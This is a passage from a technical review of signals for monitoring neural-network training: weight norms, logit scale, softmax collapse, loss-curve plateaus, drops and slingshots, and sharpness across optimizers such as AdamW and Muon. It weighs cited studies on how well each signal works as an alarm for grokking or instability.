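In practice, AdamW's norm settles far below its limit, at the level where growth from updates cancels shrinkage from decay. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) estimates this level as about √(KCη/λ) for the L2 norm of a K × C matrix. For the 128 × 128 matrix with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, that is about 4. The formula implies that a learning-rate schedule can move the norm without any change in what the network has learned. If the learning rate drops to a quarter and stays there long enough, the norm settles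 at half its earlier level, which triggers an alarm set for a 20% fall.

Wang measured how much results differed between optimizers in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001. The study also separated Muon into its two components, orthogonalization (replacing the momentum matrix with UVᵀ) and the scaling factor for the matrix's shape. The table gives averages over five runs, taken when the network first reached 95% held-out accuracy.

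| Optimizer | Largest singular value | Steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 5.5 | 1,856 |
| Muon without scaling | 6.2 | 1,744 |
| Muon without orthogonalization | 11.0 | 3,088 |
| AdamW | 15.9 | 2,372 |

An alarm that fires when the largest singular value falls to 16 would fire at about the right time under AdamW but too early under Muon, and from the first step if the network started below 16. A threshold of 5.5 would work for Muon but miss the event under AdamW. The networks trained with orthogonalization also use Fourier frequencies differently, so their low singular values probably reflect a different solution rather than a later stage of the same one.

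These values do not test the 1/λ ceiling because Wang does not report the decay coefficient. Muon matrices may have lower norms partly because they grow more slowly and training was short. An orthogonalized update without scaling can raise the largest singular value by at most about η per step, or roughly 1.7 over 1,744 steps at this learning rate. AdamW moves each weight by about η per step, so the largest singular value of a 128 × 128 matrix can rise by about 128η per step if all the moves line up.

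### Why normalization layers cut the link

Normalization layers make weight norm less informative with any optimizer, because they cancel the scale of the weights that feed into them. If a layer produces the activations 1 and 3, doubling its weights changes them to 2 and 6, but LayerNorm turns both pairs into −1 and 1.

This also affects how the norm changes during training. If rescaling W leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient G has no component along W, and a plain gradient step is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras's theorem,

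‖W − ηG‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖G‖².

Without weight decay, every such step increases the norm, whatever the network is learning, so a rising norm is evidence only that training has continued.

The norm still affects how fast the network learns. An update of a given size rotates a weight matrix less when the matrix has a larger norm, so growth in the norm acts like a reduction in the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues recommend measuring the update relative to the weights, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖. The rescaling that makes the norm misleading does not affect this ratio, which better measures how quickly a layer is changing. But the ratio does not indicate generalization. Once the norm has settled under AdamW, the ratio is proportional to √(ηλ), so the recipe's learning rate η and weight decay λ largely determine it.

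The norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into logits, stays informative in a network with LayerNorm. In the clamp study, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm on modular addition, using different amounts of training data. The total weight norm at generalization varied by 15 to 17% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), while the unembedding norm varied by only 3 to 5%. The unembedding norm also varied by about 4% across a tenfold range of learning rates. The unembedding comes after the last LayerNorm, so LayerNorm doesn't cancel its scale, and doubling it doubles every logit.

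That makes the unembedding norm a better candidate for an alarm, but it gives only weak control over generalization. When Truong and colleagues held it above its usual value, generalization took at most about twice as long, and holding the norm of an earlier group of weights had a comparable effect. The unembedding norm's value at generalization depends on weight decay and the modulus, as the critical norm does in networks without normalization. In many models, LayerNorm also multiplies its output by trainable gains. If those gains grow while the unembedding shrinks, the logits can stay the same size. Measuring the logits directly avoids this problem.

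### Norm or logit scale

The unembedding result suggests that the norm matters because it sets the size of the logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) tested this in MLPs without normalization, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. The experiment held the weight norm fixed, as in the clamp study, and divided the logits by a fixed number, called the temperature, before computing the loss. Raising the temperature makes the logits smaller without changing the weight norm.

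The table gives results for addition modulo 59, with 12 runs per row. The logit scale is the average length of the logit vector after division by the temperature, measured when the network generalizes.

| Weight norm | Temperature | Logit scale | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical norm | 1 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 15% higher | 1 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 15% higher | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
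| 15% higher | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm more than tripled the time to generalize. Using a higher temperature to bring the logit scale back to 23.9, with the norm still 15% too high, removed 83% of the extra time, and 89% for addition modulo 97. The time to memorize hardly changed with temperature, so the higher temperature did not simply speed up all of training.

Truong then combined four norms with three temperatures. The logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to generalize, and adding the norm raised this by only 1 to 2 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence than the temperature test, because the logit scale was measured when the network generalized and may partly result from the delay. Runs with similar logit scales could also differ in how long they took. On addition modulo 59, a network at the critical norm had a logit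 scale of 23.9 and generalized in 3,675 steps, while one with a norm 10% higher and a temperature of 1.3 had a scale of 23.2 and took 4,600.

The logit scale did not predict the delay well in another architecture. In a transformer without LayerNorm, with the norm again 15% above the critical value, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 cut the time to generalize from 16,112 steps to 3,462, but the logit scale rose from 165 to 177. At the critical norm, the network generalized after 1,238 steps with the highest logit scale of the three, 208. A monitor that predicted longer delays from larger logits would have put these runs in the wrong order. Truong attributes this to the transformer's large and erratic logits, which make the scale at a single step a noisy measurement.

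The loss function matters too. Under mean-squared error, each logit has a target value, and overshooting it increases the loss. The logit scale therefore stayed near the same level in all of Truong's runs with this loss, and changing the temperature barely affected it. A 15% higher norm still made generalization take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy. The cause of this smaller effect is unknown. A team that switched from cross-entropy to mean-squared error could no longer get useful information from the logit scale and would have to recalibrate anything based on the norm.

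### When the loss rounds to zero

Prieto and colleagues found that, after memorization, cross-entropy gradients point largely along the existing weights, especially in the last layers, where the cosine similarity reached 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Most of the update then enlarges the weights, and therefore the logits, which reduces the loss without changing any answer.

To test whether this growth delays generalization, they built an optimizer, ⊥Grad, that removes the part of the gradient along the weights. Networks trained with it generalized without the long plateau and without weight decay. The SGD version takes steps at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem, as above, the weight norm cannot fall. An alarm set to trigger on a falling norm would never go off with this version, even though the network learns faster.

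If nothing else stops the logits from growing, rounding in the computer's arithmetic eventually does. Let the margin m be the right answer's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials. The network's probability for the right answer is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At a margin of about 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is about 0.00000006, too small to change the result when added to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Beyond that point the computed probability is exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the right answer's logit are zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities.

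They found that networks without weight decay often began to generalize, then stopped when the collapse set in. With 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and the networks generalized further. With less training data, it came earlier, sometimes before held-out accuracy had risen. This helps explain why grokking so often seems to require weight decay, which keeps the logits from growing without limit.

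StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. For a logit x, the function is x + 1 when x is zero or more and 1/(1 − x) when x is negative. If two answers have logits of 9 and −9, the softmax ratio is e⁹ to e⁻⁹, which is so large that the first answer's probability rounds to 1. With StableMax, the ratio is 10 to 0.1 and the probability is 99%, so the network still receives a gradient.

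*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) removes the rounding error without changing the loss. Its code computes the gradient for the right answer's logit from the gradients for the other logits, so it never has to add a tiny number to 1. In networks trained without weight decay on a task with squared numbers, test accuracy under the standard code fell from 61% to 23% when the margin reached 16.6. Under the corrected code, it kept rising and reached 85%.

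The two repairs lead to very different logits. In transformers trained on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the final margin was 17.9 with the corrected cross-entropy and about 3,200 with StableMax, although both kinds of network averaged at least 97% test accuracy. A margin threshold set under one repair would be off by a factor of more than 100 under the other.

The level of the margin also depends on ε, the small constant that Adam and AdamW add to the divisor when rescaling a gradient, to prevent division by zero. Few people would think of ε as part of the recipe. While gradients are much larger than ε, the steps stay nearly full size even as the gradients shrink. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin, so the steps begin to shrink when e⁻ᵐ approaches ε, and weight decay then stops the margin's growth. Barron and colleagues predict that the margin levels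 off near ln(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸ the prediction is 18.4 and the measured value is 17.9. For ε = 10⁻¹² they are 27.6 and 27.4. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising past this level.

Rounding errors also affect some of the evidence on the weight norm. Truong repeated two of the clamp experiments on addition modulo 59 in 64-bit arithmetic. The results matched those from 32-bit arithmetic when the norm was 15% above its critical value. At 25% above, networks in 32-bit arithmetic generalized after about 25,000 steps, with softmax collapse on 31% of the training examples, but networks in 64-bit arithmetic had not generalized by step 60,000. The clamp study's finding that networks generalize at every fixed norm is therefore reliable only up to about 15% above the critical norm. Beyond that, some of the reported generalization times may be caused by rounding errors.

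Barron and colleagues note that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Softmax collapse is mainly a danger for the toy experiments used to build monitors. If it stops a run, the network may appear unable to generalize under the new recipe when the real problem is how the code computes the loss.

### Which norm to watch

For most recipes, another quantity is a better choice than the total L2 norm, but these studies did not test any of the alternatives as an alarm with a fixed threshold and a false-alarm rate. The table lists the most promising quantity for each recipe and the main reason for caution.

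| Recipe | Quantity to track | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, cross-entropy, no normalization | Total L2 norm and logit scale | Levels change with decay, task and architecture |
| Weight decay, cross-entropy, LayerNorm before the output | Unembedding norm and logit scale | Trainable gains can offset the unembedding |
| Weight decay, mean-squared error | Total L2 norm | Smaller effect, with an unknown cause |
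| L1 or nuclear-norm penalty | The norm in the penalty | Can fall without generalization |
| Muon with weight decay | Largest singular value of each matrix, relative to 1/λ | No demonstrated link to the time of generalization |
| No penalty | No norm | Rises whether or not the network generalizes |

When a recipe mixes optimizers, the total weight norm can hide changes in individual matrices. Wang's Muon runs, for example, used AdamW for the embedding and unembedding. The total then combines matrices trained with different update rules, and a fall in one can cancel a rise in another. Logging each matrix's norm separately adds almost no overhead.

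A team can also test whether a weight matrix's norm affects the network's outputs by taking a checkpoint trained with its own recipe, multiplying that matrix by 1.1 and comparing the logits before and after. If the logits do not change, the norm can affect only the speed of learning, and a threshold taken from a network without normalization has no basis. If they change, the norm may still be worth tracking, but the team needs runs with known outcomes to learn what level to expect.

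## Loss-curve shapes

Every training run records its loss, so a monitor based on the shape of the loss curve needs no extra measurements. People often take a plateau to mean that learning has stalled and a sudden drop to mean that the network has gained a skill. Researchers have also linked regular spikes and early oscillation to grokking. But each of these shapes has other causes, many of which are part of the training recipe.

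### Plateaus

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a range they had chosen before starting the runs. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% over this range and training accuracy stayed at 100%. Held-out accuracy meanwhile rose from zero to above 90%.

Once the network gets every training answer right, cross-entropy depends only on how confident it is. Weight decay can hold that confidence steady while the features change, so the loss can stay flat. The optimizer also matters because its step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. It gave the hidden layer orthogonalized updates like Muon's, without momentum, and scaled the output layer's updates to a fixed length. The weights can therefore keep moving while the loss is flat. In a one-block transformer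 trained with similar updates, the training loss even rose as held-out accuracy approached 100%.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. That layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The hidden layer therefore contained what the network needed to generalize long before the network's own output layer used it.

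Other plateaus come before the network can do the task at all. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, binary multiplication and several graph problems. No network trained on the same example twice, so there was no memorization phase like the one in grokking. As training compute increased, the validation loss stayed flat or fell slowly and then dropped abruptly, most clearly in six of the tasks. The same pattern appeared within single runs.

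To find out what the networks learned before the drop, Naidu and colleagues looked for the intermediate results of textbook algorithms, such as the carry bits in addition. They used linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. They trained each probe on 10,000 held-out examples and used probes on a network with random weights as a baseline. While the loss was still flat, the probes could already read some carry bits and, in breadth-first search, the queue of vertices waiting to be visited. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features", and they call features that became readable only during or after the drop "loud features".

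A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also removed some of the features. If a probe has weights w and bias b, they replaced each activation x with

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w.

This is the smallest change that makes the probe assign a probability of 50% to each value of the feature. The table shows how it affected the test loss.

| Task | Feature removed | Original loss | Loss without feature | Loss without a random direction |
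|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition | Bit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition | Bit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| 16-bit multiplication | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Most of the features mattered, although removing one bit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition. The addition losses before ablation were close to zero, so these networks had already mastered the task. The ablations therefore show that a trained network relies on the carry, but not that learning the carry during the plateau caused the later drop in loss.

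Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, perhaps because the networks switched to other representations. A monitor that tracked one of these probes would show a decline just after the network had succeeded. All the runs used AdamW with a cosine learning-rate schedule, so they don't show whether the features would appear as early under another recipe.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give more direct evidence of cause. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighboring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but a growing share of the network's attention went to the numbers needed for each sum. Multiplying the attention on those numbers by 10 shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. They used Adam without weight decay and found similar training dynamics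 with SGD, so the hidden progress does not depend on an adaptive optimizer.

During the plateau, the network also tended to repeat the same output, and its activations at different positions became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu found both signs early in the training of the open language models Pythia and OLMo. Neither sign is specific to a skill, so a team cannot use them to predict what the model is about to learn.

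### Sudden drops

A sudden drop in loss can be good evidence that a network has learned something, but it gives little warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying. An alarm on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, had a median lead time of 50 steps and came 25 steps late in at least one run. An alarm on an attention mechanism that forms earlier had a median lead time of 975 steps. Both alarms ranked the runs by learning time equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, so the difference in lead time would not have been visible from the correlation alone.

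The learning-rate schedule can also make the loss drop. Many language models use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss landscape to a river valley. The river descends slowly, and progress along it lowers the loss permanently. Noisy gradients push the weights up the valley's sides, which adds a "hill component" to the loss. This component is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the loss drops when the schedule lowers the rate.

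Suppose the river is at a loss of 2.00 and the hill component adds 0.20. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces the hill component to 0.02, so the loss falls from 2.20 to 2.02 even if the weights make no progress along the river. In practice they do make some progress during the decay, and the network may also gain a skill then, but the drop in loss does not show whether it has.

One way to check whether the learning-rate schedule caused a drop in loss is to start the same decay from an earlier checkpoint. If the loss drops by a similar amount, the schedule is the likely cause. Gopalani and Hu used a constant learning rate, so a schedule cannot have caused the drops they observed.

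### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, described training-loss spikes that recur regularly late in training. After a network fits its training data, the norm of its last layer grows rapidly. The training loss then spikes, the network gets some training examples wrong again, and the norm levels off. The loss recovers and the cycle repeats. In their runs without weight decay, grokking almost always began around one of these slingshot cycles. On modular division, training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy started to improve only after step 100,000.

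They saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with SGD. The first three optimizers divide each step by a measure of recent gradient size plus a small constant, ε. When gradients become tiny, the divisor shrinks to nearly ε. With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the effective learning rate can then reach 0.001/10⁻⁸ = 100,000. Adagrad is also adaptive but did not produce slingshots, possibly because its divisor accumulates all past gradients and never shrinks.

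Thilak and colleagues suspected that such large effective steps become unstable where the loss is sharply curved. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵, which limits the effective learning rate to 100, removed the slingshots, and grokking did not occur within 500,000 steps.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the spikes to the rounding error behind softmax collapse. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits sum to zero. With three possible answers, they might be −3 × 10⁻⁸ for the right one and 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the others. Rounding sets the first to zero and leaves the other two, so the sum becomes 3 × 10⁻⁸. Each step then pushes the last layer's weights, averaged over all answers, away from the average activation vector that enters the layer. The shifted weights push the activations the opposite way. The two drifts reinforce each other and grow exponentially.

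The drift eventually shrinks some examples' margins enough for the right answer's gradient to reappear. In the case Liu and colleagues calculate, the gradient jumps from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam's divisor still reflects the smaller gradients, so the typical step in the last layer grows from about 0.00001 to 0.0004. The network's predictions become almost random and the loss spikes.

Two interventions support this explanation. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the spikes, and so did forcing the gradients to sum to zero. A third experiment explains why slingshots seemed to require an adaptive optimizer. Once the loss had reached zero, Liu and colleagues switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. The loss spiked at about the same time as under Adam, although it never recovered. Plain gradient descent can therefore produce the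 spike, but nobody would normally use such a large learning rate.

A slingshot can be informative under the original recipe. In the modular division runs by Liu and colleagues, test accuracy rose a step with each spike and eventually reached 100%. They suggest that the spikes move the weights to regions where the network generalizes better. But Thilak and colleagues obtained similar generalization without clear slingshots, either by adding weight decay or by normalizing the last layer's weights and inputs. An alarm triggered by slingshots would have missed generalization in those runs.

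The spikes can also disappear while the rounding problem remains. In a convolutional network trained on small batches, about half the examples had reached softmax collapse after a million steps. The other examples kept Adam's divisor from becoming too small, so no slingshot occurred, but the activations and logits still grew rapidly. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward probabilities slightly below 1, prevented slingshots but introduced spikes caused by the curvature of the loss. An alarm that only counts spikes could not distinguish these from slingshots.

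### Spikes from strong weight decay

Weight decay prevents slingshots, but in networks with normalization layers it can cause other spikes. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) studied the weights whose scale a normalization layer cancels. Weight decay can keep shrinking these weights with practically no effect on the network's outputs, but each halving of their norm quadruples the curvature of the loss around them.

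Gradient descent is stable only while the learning rate η times the curvature is at most 2. If the curvature is ρ/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the norm and ρ is a constant that does not depend on the scale of the weights, stability requires

‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2).

With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 50 at a norm of 2, ρ is 200 and the critical norm is 1. At that norm the curvature has risen to 200, so η times the curvature is 2. Li and colleagues use a similar boundary, based on the curvature along the gradient, to predict actual spikes. The boundary has to be recomputed during training because ρ changes as the network learns.

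Among fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay produced spikes only in those with normalization. It also led to more spikes in an image classifier and in a 187-million-parameter language model. Turning off weight decay in the language model's MLP layers made spikes less frequent and lowered the training loss.

In the smaller networks, large spikes coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below its boundary. Li and colleagues filtered out brief crossings, which often had no visible effect, and did not report a false-alarm rate. The formula also assumes gradient descent, but they trained the language model with AdamW. The boundary is a plausible basis for an instability alarm, but it would need separate testing under AdamW.

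These results show that a falling weight norm can come before a loss spike in a normalized network under strong weight decay. This reverses the usual reading, because a fall often comes before generalization in the networks without normalization described earlier.

### Early oscillation

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, proposed using the first few hundred steps of the loss curve to predict whether a network will grok. They trained two-layer transformers with AdamW on modular addition, across a grid of learning rates and decay coefficients. For each run, they removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the training loss and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations. Larger swings have higher energy, which corresponds to variance for a signal with mean zero. They compared this energy with validation accuracy at step 10,000.

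The two maps looked similar, and many of the settings that later generalized had high scores. One proposed explanation is that the loss landscape resembles a narrow valley, where the weights swing between the steep sides while moving slowly along the floor. The oscillations would then be a sign that the network is moving toward a general solution.

A resemblance between two maps is weak evidence that the score would work as an alarm. Notsawo and colleagues did not set a threshold on the score or count missed events and false alarms. The learning rate and decay coefficient also affect both early oscillation and generalization, so a team may learn little from the score that it could not infer from the settings. A better test would use the same settings with different random seeds and compare runs that grok in time with runs that do not.

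Notsawo and colleagues note that large learning rates can also increase oscillation without leading to grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes a run at a learning rate of 0.01 in which accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay high until step 11,900.

The published evidence for the oscillation score still comes mainly from one architecture trained with one optimizer. Howe included the score among the baselines in a study of 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, but gave no separate result for it.

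### Predicting outcomes from the first epochs

Early curves have a much better record of predicting the outcome of ordinary training. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used three architectures and two datasets, and varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalization. A predictor based on decision trees used these settings and measurements from the first five epochs to explain 92 to 99% of the variation in final accuracy within each combination of architecture and dataset.

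The measurements included the loss, training accuracy, the growth of the weight norm and the consistency of the gradients. To test whether the last two improved prediction, Naik and colleagues compared predictors that had no access to the training settings. Predictors that used the weight and gradient measurements along with the loss and accuracy curves explained 0.5 to 6 percentage points more of the variation than predictors that used the curves alone.

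They also applied each predictor to other architectures and datasets without retraining it. The table shows how well some of the predictors separated runs in the upper half of final accuracy from the rest. The score is the probability that a predictor ranks a random run from the upper half above a random run from the lower half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor trained on | Applied to | Score |
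|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Same architecture and dataset | 0.996 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.716 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.935 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 0.980 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.922 |

Transfer usually worked well, but the predictor trained on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, did much worse on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. Naik and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for this. The same change of architecture caused little trouble on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grayscale clothing images, so successful transfer on one dataset does not guarantee success on another.

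The predicted accuracies transferred less well than the rankings. The ResNet-18 predictor trained on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 31.3 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 3.8 for a predictor trained on Fashion-MNIST. Typical accuracy is about 22 points higher on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which explains much of the error. A team could still use such a predictor to rank runs after a change of dataset, but would need some completed runs on the new dataset to set a new threshold.

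All these runs used SGD with no learning-rate schedule, so the study does not show whether the predictions would stay accurate with another optimizer or with a schedule. It also provides little evidence about late generalization. Some of the largest errors came from runs that looked moderately successful for five epochs and then collapsed. A grokking network would pose the opposite problem, because its held-out accuracy can stay near chance until long after the forecast and then rise.

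## Gradient and curvature signals

A loss curve shows the loss at the weights a network has reached, but not how the loss changes around them. When two networks have the same loss, a small change to the weights may barely affect one but greatly increase the loss of the other. Researchers have measured this sensitivity, or curvature, to predict how well a network will generalize and to detect when a grokking network is about to generalize.

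### Sharpness and the learning rate

The most common measure of curvature is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most.

A problem with one weight shows how sharpness interacts with the learning rate η. Let the loss be ½ax², where x is the weight and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so a step of gradient descent gives

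x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η. Suppose a is 20. With η = 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x swings around zero, less each time. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the swings grow without limit. In a quadratic problem with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem, and the sharpest direction becomes unstable first.

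Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. A real network can train in this regime without diverging because its curvature changes as the weights move. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an explanation in which the growing oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

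At the edge of stability, the learning rate largely determines the sharpness, which settles near 200 with η = 0.01 and near 300 with η = 0.0067. In one run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0067 at step 6,000, and the sharpness immediately began to climb toward 300. An alarm set at a sharpness of 250 would have fired because of the cut, whatever the network was learning at the time.

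The loss function also affects measured sharpness. Under cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops late in training, because the loss has very little curvature once the network assigns high probability to its answers. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

### Different limits for Adam and Muon

Adam divides each weight's step by its own divisor, so its stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian P⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and P is a diagonal matrix of these divisors. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that in full-batch training the largest eigenvalue of this matrix typically settles near

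(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η),

where β₁ is the share of the momentum that Adam carries over from one step to the next. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η. That is 38,000 for a learning rate of 0.001 and 380,000 for 0.0001. Raising β₁ to 0.95 roughly doubles the limit, to 78/η. AdamW behaved the same way, and *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) connects crossings of Adam's limit to loss spikes.

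The ordinary sharpness kept rising in these Adam runs while the preconditioned sharpness stayed level. When a run crosses the limit, its gradients grow, and so do Adam's divisors. Larger divisors lower the preconditioned sharpness even if the loss surface is as sharp as before. Two teams monitoring "sharpness" in the same run could therefore see different trends if one measured ordinary sharpness and the other measured preconditioned sharpness.

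With small batches, the preconditioned sharpness usually stays below the limit, but the learning rate still affects it. In a translation model whose learning rate η rose over the first 40,000 steps, the preconditioned sharpness climbed to about the limit of 38/η, then fell as the increase in η lowered that limit.

Muon needs yet another definition of sharpness. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) derives a preconditioner for Muon and finds that the sharpness computed with it went well past the expected limit without the run diverging. Islamov and colleagues instead define a generalized sharpness, the largest value of dᵀHd over all update directions d of length 1, with length measured in the norm that underlies the optimizer (the spectral norm for Muon). In full-batch runs with simplified versions of Muon, the generalized sharpness settled near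 2/η. With another optimizer, which moves every weight by the same distance at each step, it reached 2/η while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below that value.

Even when sharpness is measured in the right norm, there may be no single edge of stability. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to a billion parameters with Muon without momentum. In gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, steps stop lowering the loss at the same learning rate at which successive steps exactly reverse each other. In their 130-million-parameter models, however, steps stopped lowering the loss on average before the generalized sharpness approached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and successive updates were far from exact reversals. Anyone setting an alarm for "the edge of stability" under Muon therefore has to specify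 which of these signs it tracks.

Compute is no longer the main obstacle to using sharpness. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) estimates a related quantity with fewer than ten forward passes and shows that it rises as a 7-billion-parameter model trains.

### Sharpness as a predictor of generalization

The case for flat minima assumes that the loss surface for unseen data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training surface. A small shift can change the loss a lot in a sharp region but changes it very little in a flat one.

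Dinh et al. (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the Hessian without changing any output.

Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the sharpness at a minimum is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is 2 when both weights equal 1, and about 100 when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well.

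*ASAM* (2021) uses adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. In the example, increasing both weights by 10% raises the loss by the same amount in both networks. *ASAM* tested how well this measure correlates with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on unseen data. However, it chose the size of the weight changes to maximize that correlation, so the result overstates how well the measure would predict the gap.

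Later tests were less favorable. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet and found a near-zero or negative correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error. Across the paper's experiments, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to generalization. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

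Čović and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on an image-classification task, with 64 runs each of Muon, SGD and Adam. At a constant learning rate, it correlated with the generalization gap within each optimizer (0.45 to 0.69). It predicted the gap poorly across optimizers, and with a decaying learning rate they did not find the correlation. The table shows the average adaptive sharpness at the end of training.

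| Optimizer | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |

Muon's networks were the flattest under one schedule and the sharpest under the other, while the average generalization gap stayed between 4 and 8 percentage points for every optimizer and schedule. A sharpness threshold of 1 would flag most SGD and Adam runs at a constant learning rate but no longer flag them after a change of schedule, even though their generalization would barely change.

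Recent flatness measures correct for more of the changes that affect sharpness but not the network's answers. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every possible answer leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make one flatness measure arbitrarily large, so *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) replaces that measure with its lowest value over all such equivalent networks. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) proposes a measure for convolutional networks that is unaffected by rescaling individual neurons. These corrections answer Dinh and colleagues for the transformations they cover. They do not ensure that readings are comparable across recipes, since adaptive sharpness already corrects for rescaling and still differed between optimizers.

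### The commutator defect

The commutator defect measures whether the order of gradient steps on two batches matters. Both orders lead to the same weights if the gradients are constant nearby. But where the loss surface curves, the first step changes the gradient for the second, so the two orders can lead to different weights.

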